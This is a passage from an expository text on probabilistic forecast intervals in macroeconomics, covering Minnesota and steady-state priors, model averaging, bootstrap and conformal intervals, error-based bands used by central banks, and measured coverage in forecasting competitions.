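### The Minnesota prior

A flat prior widens the interval to allow for coefficient error but, unlike an informative prior, does not reduce the error. The best-known informative prior is the Minnesota prior, which the economist Robert Litterman introduced in 1979 and which is named after the state where he worked.

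Litterman's starting point was that most US macroeconomic series look roughly like random walks. In each equation of the VAR, the prior for the variable's own first lag is therefore a normal distribution centred on 1, and the priors for all the other lags are centred on 0. *Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models* (2026) gives two beliefs behind the prior's standard deviations. Recent lags are more informative than distant ones, and a variable's own past is more relevant than the past of other variables. In the equation for variable $j$, the standard deviation is

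$$\frac{\pi_1}{l^{\pi_3}}\ \text{for its own lag } l,\qquad \frac{\pi_1\pi_2}{l^{\pi_3}}\cdot\frac{s_j}{s_r}\ \text{for lag } l \text{ of another variable } r .$$

The parameter $\pi_1$ sets the overall tightness of the prior, $\pi_2$ sets the extra tightness on other variables, and $\pi_3$ controls how fast the prior tightens with the lag. The ratio of residual standard deviations, $s_j/s_r$, adjusts for units. Litterman found that values of about 0.2, 0.2 and 1 gave good forecasts.

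A prior acts like extra data, and Litterman's prior can be added to the regression as artificial observations. The table shows how many quarters of data the prior is equivalent to in a VAR where every series has the same variance and shock size as growth in the running example.

| Lag | Own lags: prior standard deviation | Equivalent quarters | Other variables: prior standard deviation | Equivalent quarters |
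|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 19 | 0.040 | 469 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 75 | 0.020 | 1,875 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 169 | 0.013 | 4,219 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 300 | 0.010 | 7,500 |

With 40 real quarters, the data receive about two thirds of the weight in the estimate for a variable's own first lag and 8% in the estimate for the first lag of another variable.

Forecasters adjust the prior mean of the first own lag to suit the series. A mean of 1 is a poor guess for a growth rate, which tends to return to its average. Clark used a mean of 0.25 for GDP growth and 0.8 for the other variables, and set $\pi_2$ to a looser 0.5. The steady-state VAR in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers* uses a mean of 0 for one of its three series and 0.6 for the other two.

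### When shrinkage narrows an interval correctly

Under a flat prior, coefficient error in the 17-coefficient VAR raises the one-quarter forecast variance by 17/40, or 42.5%. If the prior for a coefficient is worth $r$ quarters of data, that coefficient contributes $1/(40+r)$ instead of $1/40$. The table adds up these contributions for a typical starting point, assuming that the predictors are uncorrelated and the size of the shocks is known.

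| Prior | Equivalent number of free coefficients | Extra variance | 95% half-width, in shock standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 17 | 42.5% | 2.34 |
| Minnesota, Clark's tightness | 4.0 | 10% | 2.06 |
| Minnesota, Litterman's tightness | 2.7 | 7% | 2.02 |
| True coefficients known | 0 | none | 1.96 |

With Litterman's values, the VAR has about as much estimation error as a regression with three coefficients, and its interval is 14% narrower than under the flat prior. If the true coefficients are scattered around the prior means about as widely as the prior assumes, the narrower interval still covers 95% of outcomes, because the forecasts are more accurate.

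Forecasting records support the gain in accuracy. Litterman began issuing monthly forecasts from a six-variable VAR in 1980. According to Karlsson, over the next five years they beat commercial forecasts for output, investment and unemployment but were among the worst for inflation and the Treasury bill rate. Karlsson also describes a test of Bayesian VARs with 3, 7 and 22 variables on US output, prices and interest rates. Forecast errors fell as the model grew with Bayesian estimation, but not with least squares.

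### When it narrows an interval wrongly

Suppose the interest rate matters as much as past growth in the growth equation, with a coefficient of 0.5 on the rate's first lag. Litterman's prior shrinks the estimate to about 0.04. The missed effect goes into the residuals and makes the estimated shocks larger, so the one-quarter interval is still about wide enough on average. But when the interest rate is two standard deviations from its mean, the forecast is off by about one shock standard deviation, and a 95% interval covers only about 88% of outcomes.

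At longer horizons, a wrong prior can also make the interval too narrow on average. For example, if a persistent series has a true $\phi$ of 0.9, the least-squares estimate from 40 quarters averages 0.81. The table shows how two priors on $\phi$, both with a standard deviation of 0.2, affect the forecast standard deviation eight quarters ahead. The calculation uses the average estimate of $\phi$ and leaves out the uncertainty around it.

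| Prior for $\phi$ | Resulting estimate | Forecast standard deviation, in shock standard deviations | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.81 | 1.68 | 19% |
| Centred on 1 | 0.84 | 1.80 | 13% |
| Centred on 0 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 35% |

Both informative priors reduce the uncertainty about $\phi$ by the same amount. The prior centred on 1 also offsets part of the least-squares bias, while the prior centred on 0 adds to it. A forecaster who applies a growth-rate prior to inflation or an interest rate risks getting the result in the last row of the table.

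### Priors on the long-run mean

The Minnesota prior provides no information about the mean to which forecasts return, and short samples provide little. For the persistent series above, the estimated mean has a standard error of about 1.6 shock standard deviations. The standard deviation of a far-ahead forecast, in the same units, is 2.3 if the forecaster knows the mean and 2.8 otherwise, so knowing it would make the interval 18% narrower.

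Economists often do have a view about this level. A central bank may have an inflation target, for example. Villani (2009), in *Steady-state priors for vector autoregressions*, therefore wrote the VAR in terms of deviations from the mean,

$$\Pi(L)\,(y_t-\psi)=\varepsilon_t ,$$

where $\Pi(L)$ collects the lag coefficients and $\psi$ is the vector of long-run means, or steady states. The forecaster can then put a prior directly on $\psi$. In the ordinary form of the VAR, the mean is a complicated function of the intercepts and all the lag coefficients, so a sensible prior on it is hard to specify.

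Villani tested the method on Sweden, which had a financial crisis and adopted an inflation target in the 1990s. The priors centred the means on their expected post-crisis levels. For 1999–2005, the forecasts of Swedish variables were considerably better than those of a standard Bayesian VAR. In a similar exercise by Beechey and Österholm, which Karlsson summarizes, priors centred on the inflation target helped greatly in Australia, New Zealand and Sweden, less in Canada and not at all in the United Kingdom. These comparisons concern point forecasts, so they show that the priors centred the intervals better, but not whether the widths were right.

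The long-run information can also come from surveys or economic theory. Jonathan Wright set the prior means to the latest long-run forecasts from a survey of professional forecasters. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri used economic theory about how series move together in the long run, and reported substantially better forecasts.

### Choosing how tight the prior should be

Forecasters can use Litterman's default values, or pick the tightness that forecast best over a training period. A third option is to maximize the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the whole data set under the model and the prior, averaged over the parameters. *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022) notes that it factors into one-step forecasts:

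$$p(\text{data})=\prod_{t} p(y_t\mid y_{t-1},\dots,y_1).$$

Each factor of the marginal likelihood is the density that the model, fitted only to earlier data, assigned to the next observation. A very loose prior makes early forecasts wide and erratic, and a very tight one puts forecasts in the wrong place. Both tend to give the observations low density, so the marginal likelihood usually peaks somewhere in between.

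After choosing the tightness by maximization, the forecaster treats it as known, which repeats the plug-in mistake at the level of the prior. The hierarchical approach that Giannone and colleagues proposed in 2012 gives the tightness its own prior, with a mode of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and draws a new value in each repetition, so the interval also reflects uncertainty about the tightness. This may matter little in practice, since *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024) found that the two approaches gave very similar results on a large set of US monthly series.

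*Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* evaluated full forecast distributions and found that learning the prior's tightness from the data always improved on the fixed default. Karlsson reviews a 2011 study of 18 US series in which Carriero, Clark and Marcellino found only small gains in point forecasts and recommended simple settings. The two findings are compatible because a prior can improve the width of a forecast distribution more than its centre.

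Outliers can distort a choice based on log scores. If a model assumes normal shocks, a quarter six standard deviations from its forecast adds 18 to the part of the log score that depends on the forecast error, as much as 36 ordinary quarters, which add about 0.5 each.

### Averaging over models

The same logic extends to uncertainty about which model is right. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, in *Bayesian model averaging*, describe the method of that name, which gives each candidate a prior probability and updates it:

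$$P(M_i\mid\text{data})=\frac{p(\text{data}\mid M_i)\,P(M_i)}{\sum_j p(\text{data}\mid M_j)\,P(M_j)} .$$

The predictive distribution is the average of the models' own distributions with these weights. With two models, forecasts $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and weights $P_1$ and $P_2$, the variance between the models, which adds to their average variance, is

$$P_1P_2\,(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 .$$

In the running example, the data favour the AR(1) over a random walk by about 8 to 1, using the BIC as an approximation. The year-ahead forecast is 0.55 from the AR(1) and 1.30 from the random walk. The year-ahead interval depends heavily on the prior probability the forecaster gives the random walk.

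| Prior probability of a random walk | Posterior probability | Variance between models | Forecast standard deviation, year ahead | Increase over the AR(1) alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 0.02 | 0.97 | 5% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.06 | 1.09 | 19% |
| 80% | 34% | 0.13 | 1.36 | 47% |

Most of the increase comes from the random walk's own large variance, which gets more weight as its probability rises.

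The model weights also depend on the priors within each model. If the forecaster doubles the range of values that the AR(1)'s prior allows for $\phi$, the prior density halves, and so does the probability of the data under the AR(1). The posterior probability of the random walk rises from 11% to 20%, although the fitted AR(1) and its forecasts barely change. A flat prior over an infinite range makes the model weights arbitrary, except, as Karlsson notes, when it applies to parameters that all the models share, such as the error variance. A forecaster who wants to average models therefore can't use the flat priors that reproduce the classical intervals.

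The formula for the weights also assumes that one of the candidate models is true. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes the main objection as a logical tension, since the forecaster assigns each model a probability of being true while knowing that none is. The statistician Edward George replied that averaging still helps, because a weighted mixture is a richer model than any of its components and can get closer to the truth when no candidate is true.

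That reply is strongest in short samples, where several models keep some weight. With 80 quarters and the same estimates, the random walk's posterior probability would fall below one in a thousand, and the averaged interval would be the AR(1)'s. If growth followed some third process, such as one with a drifting mean, the average would then offer no protection. Averaging also can't correct an error that all the candidate models share. For the oil-price forecasts made in 1980, the averaged range was much wider but still missed the outcome.

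### Bayesian and bootstrap intervals compared

In the running example, the bootstrap simulates every history with $\phi = 0.5$, and the re-estimated coefficients average about 0.44 because least squares is biased downwards. The Bayesian posterior describes which values of $\phi$ are plausible given the observed history. With a flat prior it is centred on 0.5, because the bias arises across repeated samples and the posterior depends only on the observed one.

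Bayesian and bootstrap methods agree closely when the sample is long, the shocks are normal and the prior is weak. They differ most in short samples of persistent series. In the example with a true $\phi$ of 0.9, the flat-prior posterior is centred on 0.81 on average, the uncorrected bootstrap distribution on 0.72, and the bias-corrected bootstrap distribution on about 0.90.

A bootstrap takes the shape of the shocks from the residuals, while the standard Bayesian VAR assumes normal shocks unless the forecaster builds in fat or lopsided tails. But a Bayesian forecaster can use knowledge from outside the sample, such as an inflation target, and can calculate a probability for each candidate model, neither of which a basic bootstrap allows. Both methods still depend on the form of the model.

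Computing time depends on the prior. For a VAR with a flat prior, Bayesian simulation takes less computation than a bootstrap, because the forecaster fits the model once and draws coefficients from a known distribution instead of re-estimating the model on artificial histories. The same is true of the normal-Wishart prior, which also has an exact posterior, but this prior cannot shrink the coefficients on other variables' lags more strongly than those on a variable's own lags.

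Priors without that restriction usually require Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which each draw starts from the previous one and the sequence gradually converges to the posterior. Successive draws are correlated, so they carry less information than independent ones. If the correlation between neighbouring draws is 0.9 and fades geometrically, 10,000 draws estimate an average about as precisely as 530 independent draws. Karlsson warns that careless use can give completely misleading results, because a chain may not have converged. Each draw also takes more computation. For 20 variables with four lags, the standard algorithm inverts a matrix with 1,620 rows at every draw, compared with 81 for the normal-Wishart prior, and the work grows roughly with the cube of the number of rows.

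For forecasts of averages over long horizons, Chudý, Karmakar and Wu (2019), in *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series*, instead found the bootstrap easier to use than the Bayesian method of Müller and Watson. The bootstrap was available in standard software, while the Bayesian method needed heavy numerical work. To save time, Chudý et al. left the re-estimation step out of the bootstrap, since it improved the intervals only slightly.

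### Coverage that depends on the prior

If the parameters are drawn from the prior and the data from the model, Bayesian 95% intervals are guaranteed to contain exactly 95% of outcomes on average. Chudý and colleagues call it a practical drawback that this coverage holds only on average over the prior. An industry has one long-run growth rate, and if that rate is far from the values that are likely under the prior, coverage for that industry can be much lower.

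In the running example, suppose the forecaster has a prior for long-run growth centred on 0.5% a quarter, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sample mean has a standard error of 0.26, so the data get only 13% of the weight. The far-ahead interval is 3% narrower than with a flat prior.

| True long-run growth, % a quarter | Coverage of the far-ahead 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 0.7 | 95% |
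| 1.0 | 93% |
| 1.5 | 85% |

Moderate mistakes in this prior do little harm to the forecast, because future shocks are much larger than the error in the mean. Large mistakes do damage, as when the true mean is ten prior standard deviations from the prior mean, a distance the forecaster considered practically impossible.

Müller and Watson (2016) widen the Bayesian interval until its coverage holds for every parameter value they consider. Roughly, they replace the chosen prior with the one that makes correct coverage hardest to achieve, and they look for the intervals that are narrowest on average among those with correct coverage. These intervals are more conservative, but they protect only against the range of models the forecaster has included.

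A simpler reply is to treat the prior as a setting of the forecasting method and judge it by how often the intervals contain the actual outcome. The forecaster computes intervals for past quarters using only earlier data, counts how many contain the outcome, and loosens or recentres the prior if too few do. This doesn't require believing that parameters are drawn from a distribution, and it also detects failures unrelated to the prior.

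Short records limit this check as well. With 40 independent forecasts, an exact two-sided test at the 5% level would detect the 85% coverage in the last row only 57% of the time. Choosing the tightness by marginal likelihood already calibrates the prior to past performance, but that performance is measured on one-quarter forecasts. A prior that does well at one quarter can still be wrong about the long-run mean. A forecaster who needs year-ahead intervals can choose the prior by its record at that horizon, although that record contains even less independent evidence.

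## Intervals built from past forecast errors

Forecasters can measure how far their past forecasts missed at each horizon and use those errors to set the width of the next interval. This works for any forecast, including one that a committee adjusts by judgment, for which no formula exists. It needs a long record of past forecasts and assumes that future errors will resemble past ones.

### What a past miss contains

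Suppose the forecaster in the running example predicted a year ago that growth in the latest quarter would be 0.6%, and the first estimate is 1.3%. The 0.7-point miss combines four quarters of shocks, errors in the coefficients, any mistake in choosing an AR(1), and the error in the early figure the forecast started from, and the forecaster doesn't have to separate them.

This is true only of forecasts made with what was known at the time. In-sample residuals would understate the error. Forecasters without an archive can recreate old forecasts by refitting the model at each past date, but if they use today's revised data, the resulting errors leave out the effect of revisions. If they chose the AR(1) after seeing all 40 quarters, the resulting errors also leave out some of the uncertainty from choosing a model.

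Past errors also have to be measured against the same release of the data that the interval is meant to cover. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) found that its growth forecasts looked better when compared with first releases than with later vintages.

### Gardner's shortcut

Williams and Goodman built intervals from real forecast errors in 1971. They fitted a model to the first part of a series, forecast the observations that followed, and recorded the errors. They then added one observation, refitted the model, and repeated the process to the end of the data. Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, wrote that the procedure was so tedious that nobody seemed to have used it since.

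Gardner's alternative fits the model only once. The forecaster uses it to make one-step forecasts across the sample, then two-step forecasts and so on, and records the standard deviation of the errors at each horizon. The multiplier comes from Chebyshev's inequality. For any distribution with a finite variance, the probability of a value more than $k$ standard deviations from the mean is at most $1/k^2$. For 95% coverage, $k$ is $\sqrt{20}$, or 4.47, instead of 1.96. In the running example, the one-quarter interval would be 0.90 ± 3.58.

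Gardner tested this on series from the M-competition, a 1982 contest between forecasting methods. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals.

| Series | Chebyshev multiplier | Normal multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Main sample of 111 | 95.8% | 79.1% |
| Quarterly series in that sample | 95.7% | 71.7% |
| Series with fewer than 20 fitted observations | 82.7% | 57.3% |
| Full collection of 1,001 | 96.4% | 78.2% |

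The 95.8% is partly luck. With correct standard deviations, the Chebyshev interval would cover nearly 100% of normal errors. But Gardner calculated the standard deviations from in-sample errors, which were too small, and the oversized multiplier happened to compensate. Gardner warned that it might not compensate in other data.

Very large errors were much more common than a normal distribution implies, even after allowing for the later errors being larger overall. If the later errors had been normal, coverage of 79.1% would mean that they were 1.56 times as large as the fitted ones, and the Chebyshev interval would have missed 0.4% of outcomes, but it missed 4.2%. Gardner noted that many of the series changed direction after the forecast date.

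### Quantiles of rolling errors

Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, build intervals from out-of-sample errors. They fit the model to a window of 30 observations, forecast beyond it, move the window forward by one period and repeat. A series of 120 observations yields 90 errors one step ahead and 81 errors ten steps ahead. For an 80% interval, they add the 10% and 90% quantiles of those errors to the point forecast. If past forecasts were too high on average, this also shifts the interval down.

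They prove that if the series is stationary (its statistical behaviour stays the same over time), coverage approaches the nominal level as the record of past errors grows, whatever model produced the forecasts. The estimation window must have a fixed length. If it grew, early errors would contain more coefficient error than later ones, and the past errors as a group would not represent the likely error in the next forecast.

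The table gives the coverage of 80% intervals in their simulations with 120 observations and normal shocks. The AR(1) has a true $\phi$ of 0.85.

| True process | Model used | Steps ahead | Plug-in | Quantiles of past errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | AR(1) | 10 | 74% | 73% |
| AR(1) | Random walk | 10 | 92% | 76% |
| Random walk | AR(1) | 10 | 67% | 71% |
| AR(1) | AR(1), forecasts too high by one shock standard deviation | 1 | 59% | 78% |

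Using past forecast errors protects against a wrong model but doesn't help when the model is right, and both intervals are then too narrow. The gain in the third row is small because the proof requires a stationary series, and a random walk is not stationary. Lee and Scholtes advise transforming such a series first, for example by forecasting its changes.

They recommend at least 120 observations for forecasts up to ten steps ahead, which is 30 years of quarterly data. They point out that the intervals do not adjust to current conditions. In their test on nine real exchange rates, one-step coverage was close to nominal on average, but Christoffersen's test rejected some of the intervals.

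### Eleven errors for each country

Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025), in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, show how far the idea can go with very little data. They use the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of annual growth and inflation, published each spring and autumn for the current and next year. For each country, variable and horizon, they take the absolute errors from the last 11 years and sort them from smallest to largest. The ninth sets the half-width of the 80% interval and the sixth that of the 50% interval. (The paper calls them the "9th largest" and "6th largest", but its quantile formula counts up from the smallest.)

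With so few errors, an interval for next year can by chance come out narrower than one for this year. Becker and colleagues don't let intervals narrow as the horizon lengthens. If the half-widths at three successive horizons are 1.2, 1.8 and 1.6 points, they average the last two and use 1.7 for both.

Using absolute errors makes every interval symmetric, so the intervals can't show that a recession is more likely than a boom. But raw errors performed worse in small samples. An interval built from raw errors may not contain the point forecast, and its coverage was sometimes about ten percentage points lower in the years used to design the method.

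Becker and colleagues chose these settings using data up to 2012 and tested them on 2013–2023. Coverage was close to nominal. In 24 tests comparing interval scores with those of an autoregression and two versions of a Bayesian VAR, the simple method was significantly better in four, all for growth at long horizons, and never significantly worse. The seven countries provide less evidence than seven independent cases would, because they all went through the pandemic and the 2022 inflation together.

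### Conformal prediction

These intervals are close relatives of conformal prediction, a method that guarantees coverage without assuming a model or a distribution. Suppose a forecaster has $k$ past absolute errors from data not used to fit the model. If the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $k+1$, the probability that it is no larger than the $r$th smallest past error is

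$$\frac{r}{k+1}.$$

With $n$ past errors, the forecaster uses the smallest $r$ for which $r/(n+1)$ is at least the nominal coverage. The ninth of 11 errors gives 9/12, or 75% coverage, slightly below the 80% that Becker and colleagues intend, so the rule selects the tenth, which gives 83%.

A 95% interval needs at least 19 errors. In the running example, fitting the AR(1) to rolling windows of 20 quarters leaves 20 one-quarter-ahead errors, and the largest of them sets the half-width. Coverage is then 20/21, or 95.2%, on average over all possible records. Coverage from a single record can be far from that average. If the errors are independent and normal, the half-width will be between 1.3 and 2.6 points for nine records out of ten. Four quarters ahead there are only 17 errors, too few for a finite 95% interval.

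The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the errors is equally probable. Economic forecast errors usually violate this. If shocks have recently become larger, the next error is more likely than the old ones to be among the largest. Errors from overlapping longer-horizon forecasts also violate it.

Adaptive versions drop the requirement by changing the target after each outcome. With a desired miss rate $\alpha$, the rule is

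$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and $\gamma$ is a small step. A miss lowers the target miss rate, which widens the next interval. Over $N$ forecasts, the actual miss rate must then fall within about $1/(\gamma N)$ of $\alpha$, however much the economy changes. With $\gamma$ at 0.05, that is two percentage points after 1,000 forecasts but 50 points after 40. The rule can also call for an infinitely wide interval after several misses. This makes it more useful for hourly electricity prices than for quarterly growth.

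### The Federal Reserve's error bands

The Federal Reserve bases its published bands on the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared forecast error. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) describes how the Fed averages the RMSEs of several private and government forecasters over the past 20 years. The Fed has published these averages since 2007 and has used them to draw fan charts since March 2017. The bands extend one RMSE on either side of the median projection of the policymakers on the Fed's interest-rate committee.

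If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero, a band of plus or minus one RMSE covers 68% of outcomes, which the Federal Reserve rounds to about 70%. If they follow a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the band covers 77%. The band also assumes that the committee forecasts about as well as the other sources. Reifschneider and Tulip found that the various sources had similar accuracy, which supports this assumption.

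The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) also gives a "range", which runs from the lowest to the highest participant's projection, and a "central tendency", which excludes the three highest and three lowest projections. Both measure disagreement among participants rather than uncertainty about the economy. If every participant projected 2% growth, both would have zero width, though the projection could still be wrong.

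An RMSE is sensitive to one extreme year. If 19 annual misses are one point each and the twentieth is six points, the RMSE is 1.66. That one year widens the band by two thirds until it drops out of the window. A quantile, such as the ninth of 11 errors ranked by size, would not change.

### Letting the width follow recent errors

Clark, McCracken and Mertens (2017), in *Modeling Time-Varying Uncertainty of Multiple-Horizon Forecast Errors*, apply stochastic volatility to the errors of a published forecast. Because errors at longer horizons overlap, their model uses changes in the forecast. Suppose forecasters expect 2.0% growth for the fourth quarter, then revise this to 1.7%, 1.5% and finally 1.6% during the quarter itself, and growth turns out to be 1.9%. The original miss of −0.1 is the sum of the three changes, −0.3, −0.2 and +0.1, and the final miss of +0.3. If forecasters use their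 information well, these pieces are uncorrelated over time, so the model can give each piece its own drifting volatility and add the pieces up.

Clark and colleagues tested the method on the average forecasts in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, comparing its bands with ones that used a constant variance calculated from the last 60 quarters of errors. For output growth from 1984 to early 2017, the constant-variance bands, nominally 68%, covered between 76.5% and 79.7% of outcomes, depending on the horizon. The bands with drifting volatility covered between 69.5% and 72.9%. Both methods used the same point forecasts, so the improvement came entirely from the width of the bands. For consumer price inflation, the two methods had about the same coverage.

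The constant-variance bands were too wide because their window contained errors from before the Great Moderation. Lengthening the window to 80 quarters often widened them further. Shortening it to 40 brought coverage for growth and one measure of inflation roughly into line with the drifting-volatility model. A well-chosen window can therefore provide much of the same improvement in coverage, but the forecaster has to choose it before knowing which length will perform well.

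### Long horizons and breaks

A 20-year window holds 80 quarterly errors at a two-year horizon, but each error combines eight quarterly shocks, and neighbouring errors share seven of them. If the shocks have equal weight, the 80 errors give about as much information about the interval's width as 15 independent errors would, and the estimated standard deviation has a standard error of about 18%. A nominal 68% band that is 18% too narrow covers 59% of outcomes, and one that is 18% too wide covers 76%. A longer window adds errors, but the older ones may come from a different economy. Becker and colleagues found that windows shorter than seven years did clearly worse than an 11-year window, while going from eight years to 11 made little difference. Their data were too short to test longer windows.

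Error-based intervals also react late to a break, and using a quantile makes this worse because it resists single outliers. The 80% interval is set by the ninth of 11 absolute errors, which is the third largest. If errors suddenly become larger than any in the window, the interval cannot become wider than the largest old error until three of the new ones have arrived, which takes three years with annual forecasts.

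Past errors can also be a poor guide when forecasters change how they work. The Bank of England's published forecasts used to represent its policy committee's best collective judgment. They are now baselines that staff propose and a majority of the committee accepts as reasonable, so the old errors may not show how accurate the new forecasts will be.

### What central banks publish in 2026

In early 2025, Becker and colleagues checked whether the main forecast reports of the G7 central banks quantified the uncertainty around their forecasts. The American, British and Italian reports did, the Japanese report did so partly, and the Canadian, French and German reports did not.

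The Bank of England used to publish fan charts based on its forecast accuracy over the previous ten years and its committee's view of the risks. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and, according to Aikman and Barwell (2026), recommended dropping the fan chart and making more use of scenarios.

In April 2026, during the war in the Middle East, the Bank of England published three scenarios and no central forecast (Reuters, 2026). In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor, a member of the Bank's policy committee, could recall only one precedent, from May 2020. In July, the Bank again published a central projection, with two scenarios beside it. In that month's *Monetary Policy Report* (Bank of England, 2026), the committee cautioned that these do not "reflect the full distribution of risks".

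The central projection in the Bank of England's November 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* is for inflation to rise to around 5% by the middle of 2027. One scenario adds another sharp rise in energy prices, and the other assumes weaker demand. The report's overview gives no probability for either.

The European Central Bank has also added scenarios. In 2017 Clark and colleagues listed it among the banks that based their forecast bands on past errors. In June 2026 it published a baseline in which energy prices fall fairly quickly, along with alternative scenarios, because the course of the war was so uncertain (ECB, 2026).

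Scenarios make sense when the main risk is unlike anything in the record of past errors. UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight points above the Bank of England's forecasts from mid-2021, and the Bank attributes about half of that miss to energy prices. Bands based on the previous decade's errors would probably not have included 11.1%. But scenarios without probabilities have no hit rate, so a central bank that publishes only those loses the main check on whether it understates its uncertainty. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found that the Bank's fan charts for inflation did fairly well on that check, and its charts for growth less well.

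## Measured coverage in macroeconomic and sectoral forecasts

On real data, nominal 95% forecast intervals often contain only 70% to 90% of outcomes. More elaborate models do not reliably fix this. When Grob and colleagues compared inflation forecasts, Bayesian VARs gave far less reliable intervals than a forecast that inflation would not change. The rule that set the width of the VARs' intervals beyond one month, rather than the VARs themselves, probably caused much of the problem.

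### Thousands of business and economic series

The largest tests come from forecasting competitions, in which the organisers hold back the last few observations of many series and compare them with the entrants' forecasts. The M-competitions, run by the statistician Spyros Makridakis, are the best known.

*A State Space Framework for Automatic Forecasting Using Exponential Smoothing Methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2000) writes each version of exponential smoothing as a state-space model, which makes it possible to calculate an interval for each. It applies the methods to series from the first and third M-competitions. In the 2002 journal version, nominal 95% intervals covered between 71% and 87% of held-back outcomes, according to *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a post on Rob Hyndman's blog, Hyndsight.

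Free Range Statistics' *Forecast Combination* (2016) ran a similar check on all 3,003 series of the third competition, using software that automatically chooses a model for each series. The table combines these results with a 1986 test by Lusk and Belhadjali on 111 series from the first competition. The last column shows how much wider the intervals needed to be, assuming normal errors and correct centring.

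| Method | Test data | Nominal coverage | Actual coverage | Extra width needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | Held-back data, 2002 paper | 95% | 71% to 87% | 29% to 85% |
| ARMA models | 111 series, first competition | 95% | about 80% | 53% |
| Exponential smoothing | 3,003 series, third competition | 95% | 90% | 19% |
| Exponential smoothing | 3,003 series, third competition | 80% | 75% | 11% |
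| ARIMA models | 3,003 series, third competition | 80% | 74% | 14% |

ARIMA models are ARMA models that the software may fit to changes in a series instead of its level. The 95% intervals from exponential smoothing need to be widened by a larger percentage than its 80% intervals. Both would need the same percentage increase if the method had only underestimated the size of normal errors. Very large errors were therefore also more common than a normal distribution allows.

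Part of the shortfall comes from software that leaves out uncertainty it could easily include. Hyndman's example is a random walk with drift, a series that changes by a fixed average amount each period plus a shock. The forecaster estimates the drift from $n$ observed changes, and an error in it accumulates with every period ahead. The forecast variance at horizon $h$ is therefore

$$\sigma^2 h\left(1+\frac{h}{n}\right),$$

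and the usual formula keeps only $\sigma^2 h$. Hyndman simulated 50 observations and forecast 40 periods ahead. At that horizon, allowing for the drift makes the interval 35% wider, and without it a nominal 95% interval covers about 85%. Two functions in the same R package gave different intervals for this model, because one included the uncertainty about the drift and the other ignored it.

Free Range Statistics' *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts* extends the test to 366 monthly, 427 quarterly and 518 yearly series from a tourism forecasting competition. Single models again had poor coverage, and earlier findings suggested that the shortfall grows as the data become less frequent. Error in the coefficients and in the choice of model should matter most for yearly series, because they are usually short.

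### Combining intervals in the M4 competition

The fourth competition, M4, covered 100,000 series, and its organisers evaluated intervals for the first time, according to *The M4 Competition*. They ranked nominal 95% intervals by the interval score, scaled so that series in different units could be averaged. The organisers' page, MOFC's *M4 competition*, also lists how far each method's coverage was from 95%.

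When coverage is pooled across many series, the gap between measured and nominal coverage can make a method look better than it is. For example, 95% intervals that cover every outcome in half the series and 90% in the other half have exactly the right coverage overall, though they are too wide in the first half and too narrow in the second. The interval score is the better guide because it penalizes both faults.

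*The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (2019) describes the very simple rule that Montero-Manso and colleagues used to produce the second-ranked intervals. They averaged the 95% limits of three basic methods, with equal weights regardless of each series' characteristics. One method repeats the latest value, another repeats the value from the same season a year earlier, and the third, theta, is a standard benchmark.

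The running example suggests why such a crude average can do well. Suppose the forecaster is unsure whether growth follows the AR(1) or a random walk and wants a 95% interval for growth four quarters ahead.

| Interval | Limits | Coverage if the AR(1) is right | Coverage if the random walk is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | −1.26 to 2.36 | 95% | 63% |
| Random walk | −2.32 to 4.92 | 99.9% | 95% |
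| Average of the two sets of limits | −1.79 to 3.64 | 99% | 85% |

The averaged interval is 50% wider than the AR(1) interval, and the extra width is unnecessary if the AR(1) model is right. If the model is wrong, the averaged interval's coverage drops to 85%, while the AR(1) interval's drops to 63%.

The blog Free Range Statistics had tried a more cautious rule, which takes the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit from all the models. In this example, the rule gives the random walk's interval, because that interval contains the other one. A critic quoted in the blog's slides objected that "you only need one bad model" to ruin the result. Averaging reduces the effect of one very wide interval but doesn't eliminate it.

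### Inflation forecasts for three economies

Forecasting competitions pool thousands of unrelated series, so they give little information about any one variable that matters to policy. Grob and colleagues forecast year-on-year consumer price inflation in the United States, Switzerland and the euro area. Each month they re-estimated every model on the data up to that point and forecast 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. The records end in April 2025 and contain 470 one-month-ahead forecasts for the United States (starting in 1986), 305 for Switzerland (starting in 2000) and 175 for the euro area (starting in late 2010).

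The models differ in how they set the width of the interval as well as in how they forecast.

| Model | Point forecast | How the width is set beyond one month |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Latest inflation rate | Average squared error of its own past forecasts at that horizon |
| Rolling mean | Average of the last 20 months | The same, made 2.5% wider for error in the average |
| AR(1) in changes | Latest rate plus a share of last month's change, carried forward | Formula for the fitted model |
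| Last 20 months | None | The last 20 inflation rates, treated as equally likely outcomes |
| BVAR, with three different priors | 18 to 20 series, each predicted from last month's values of all of them | Sum of the one-month variances, treating the errors as independent |
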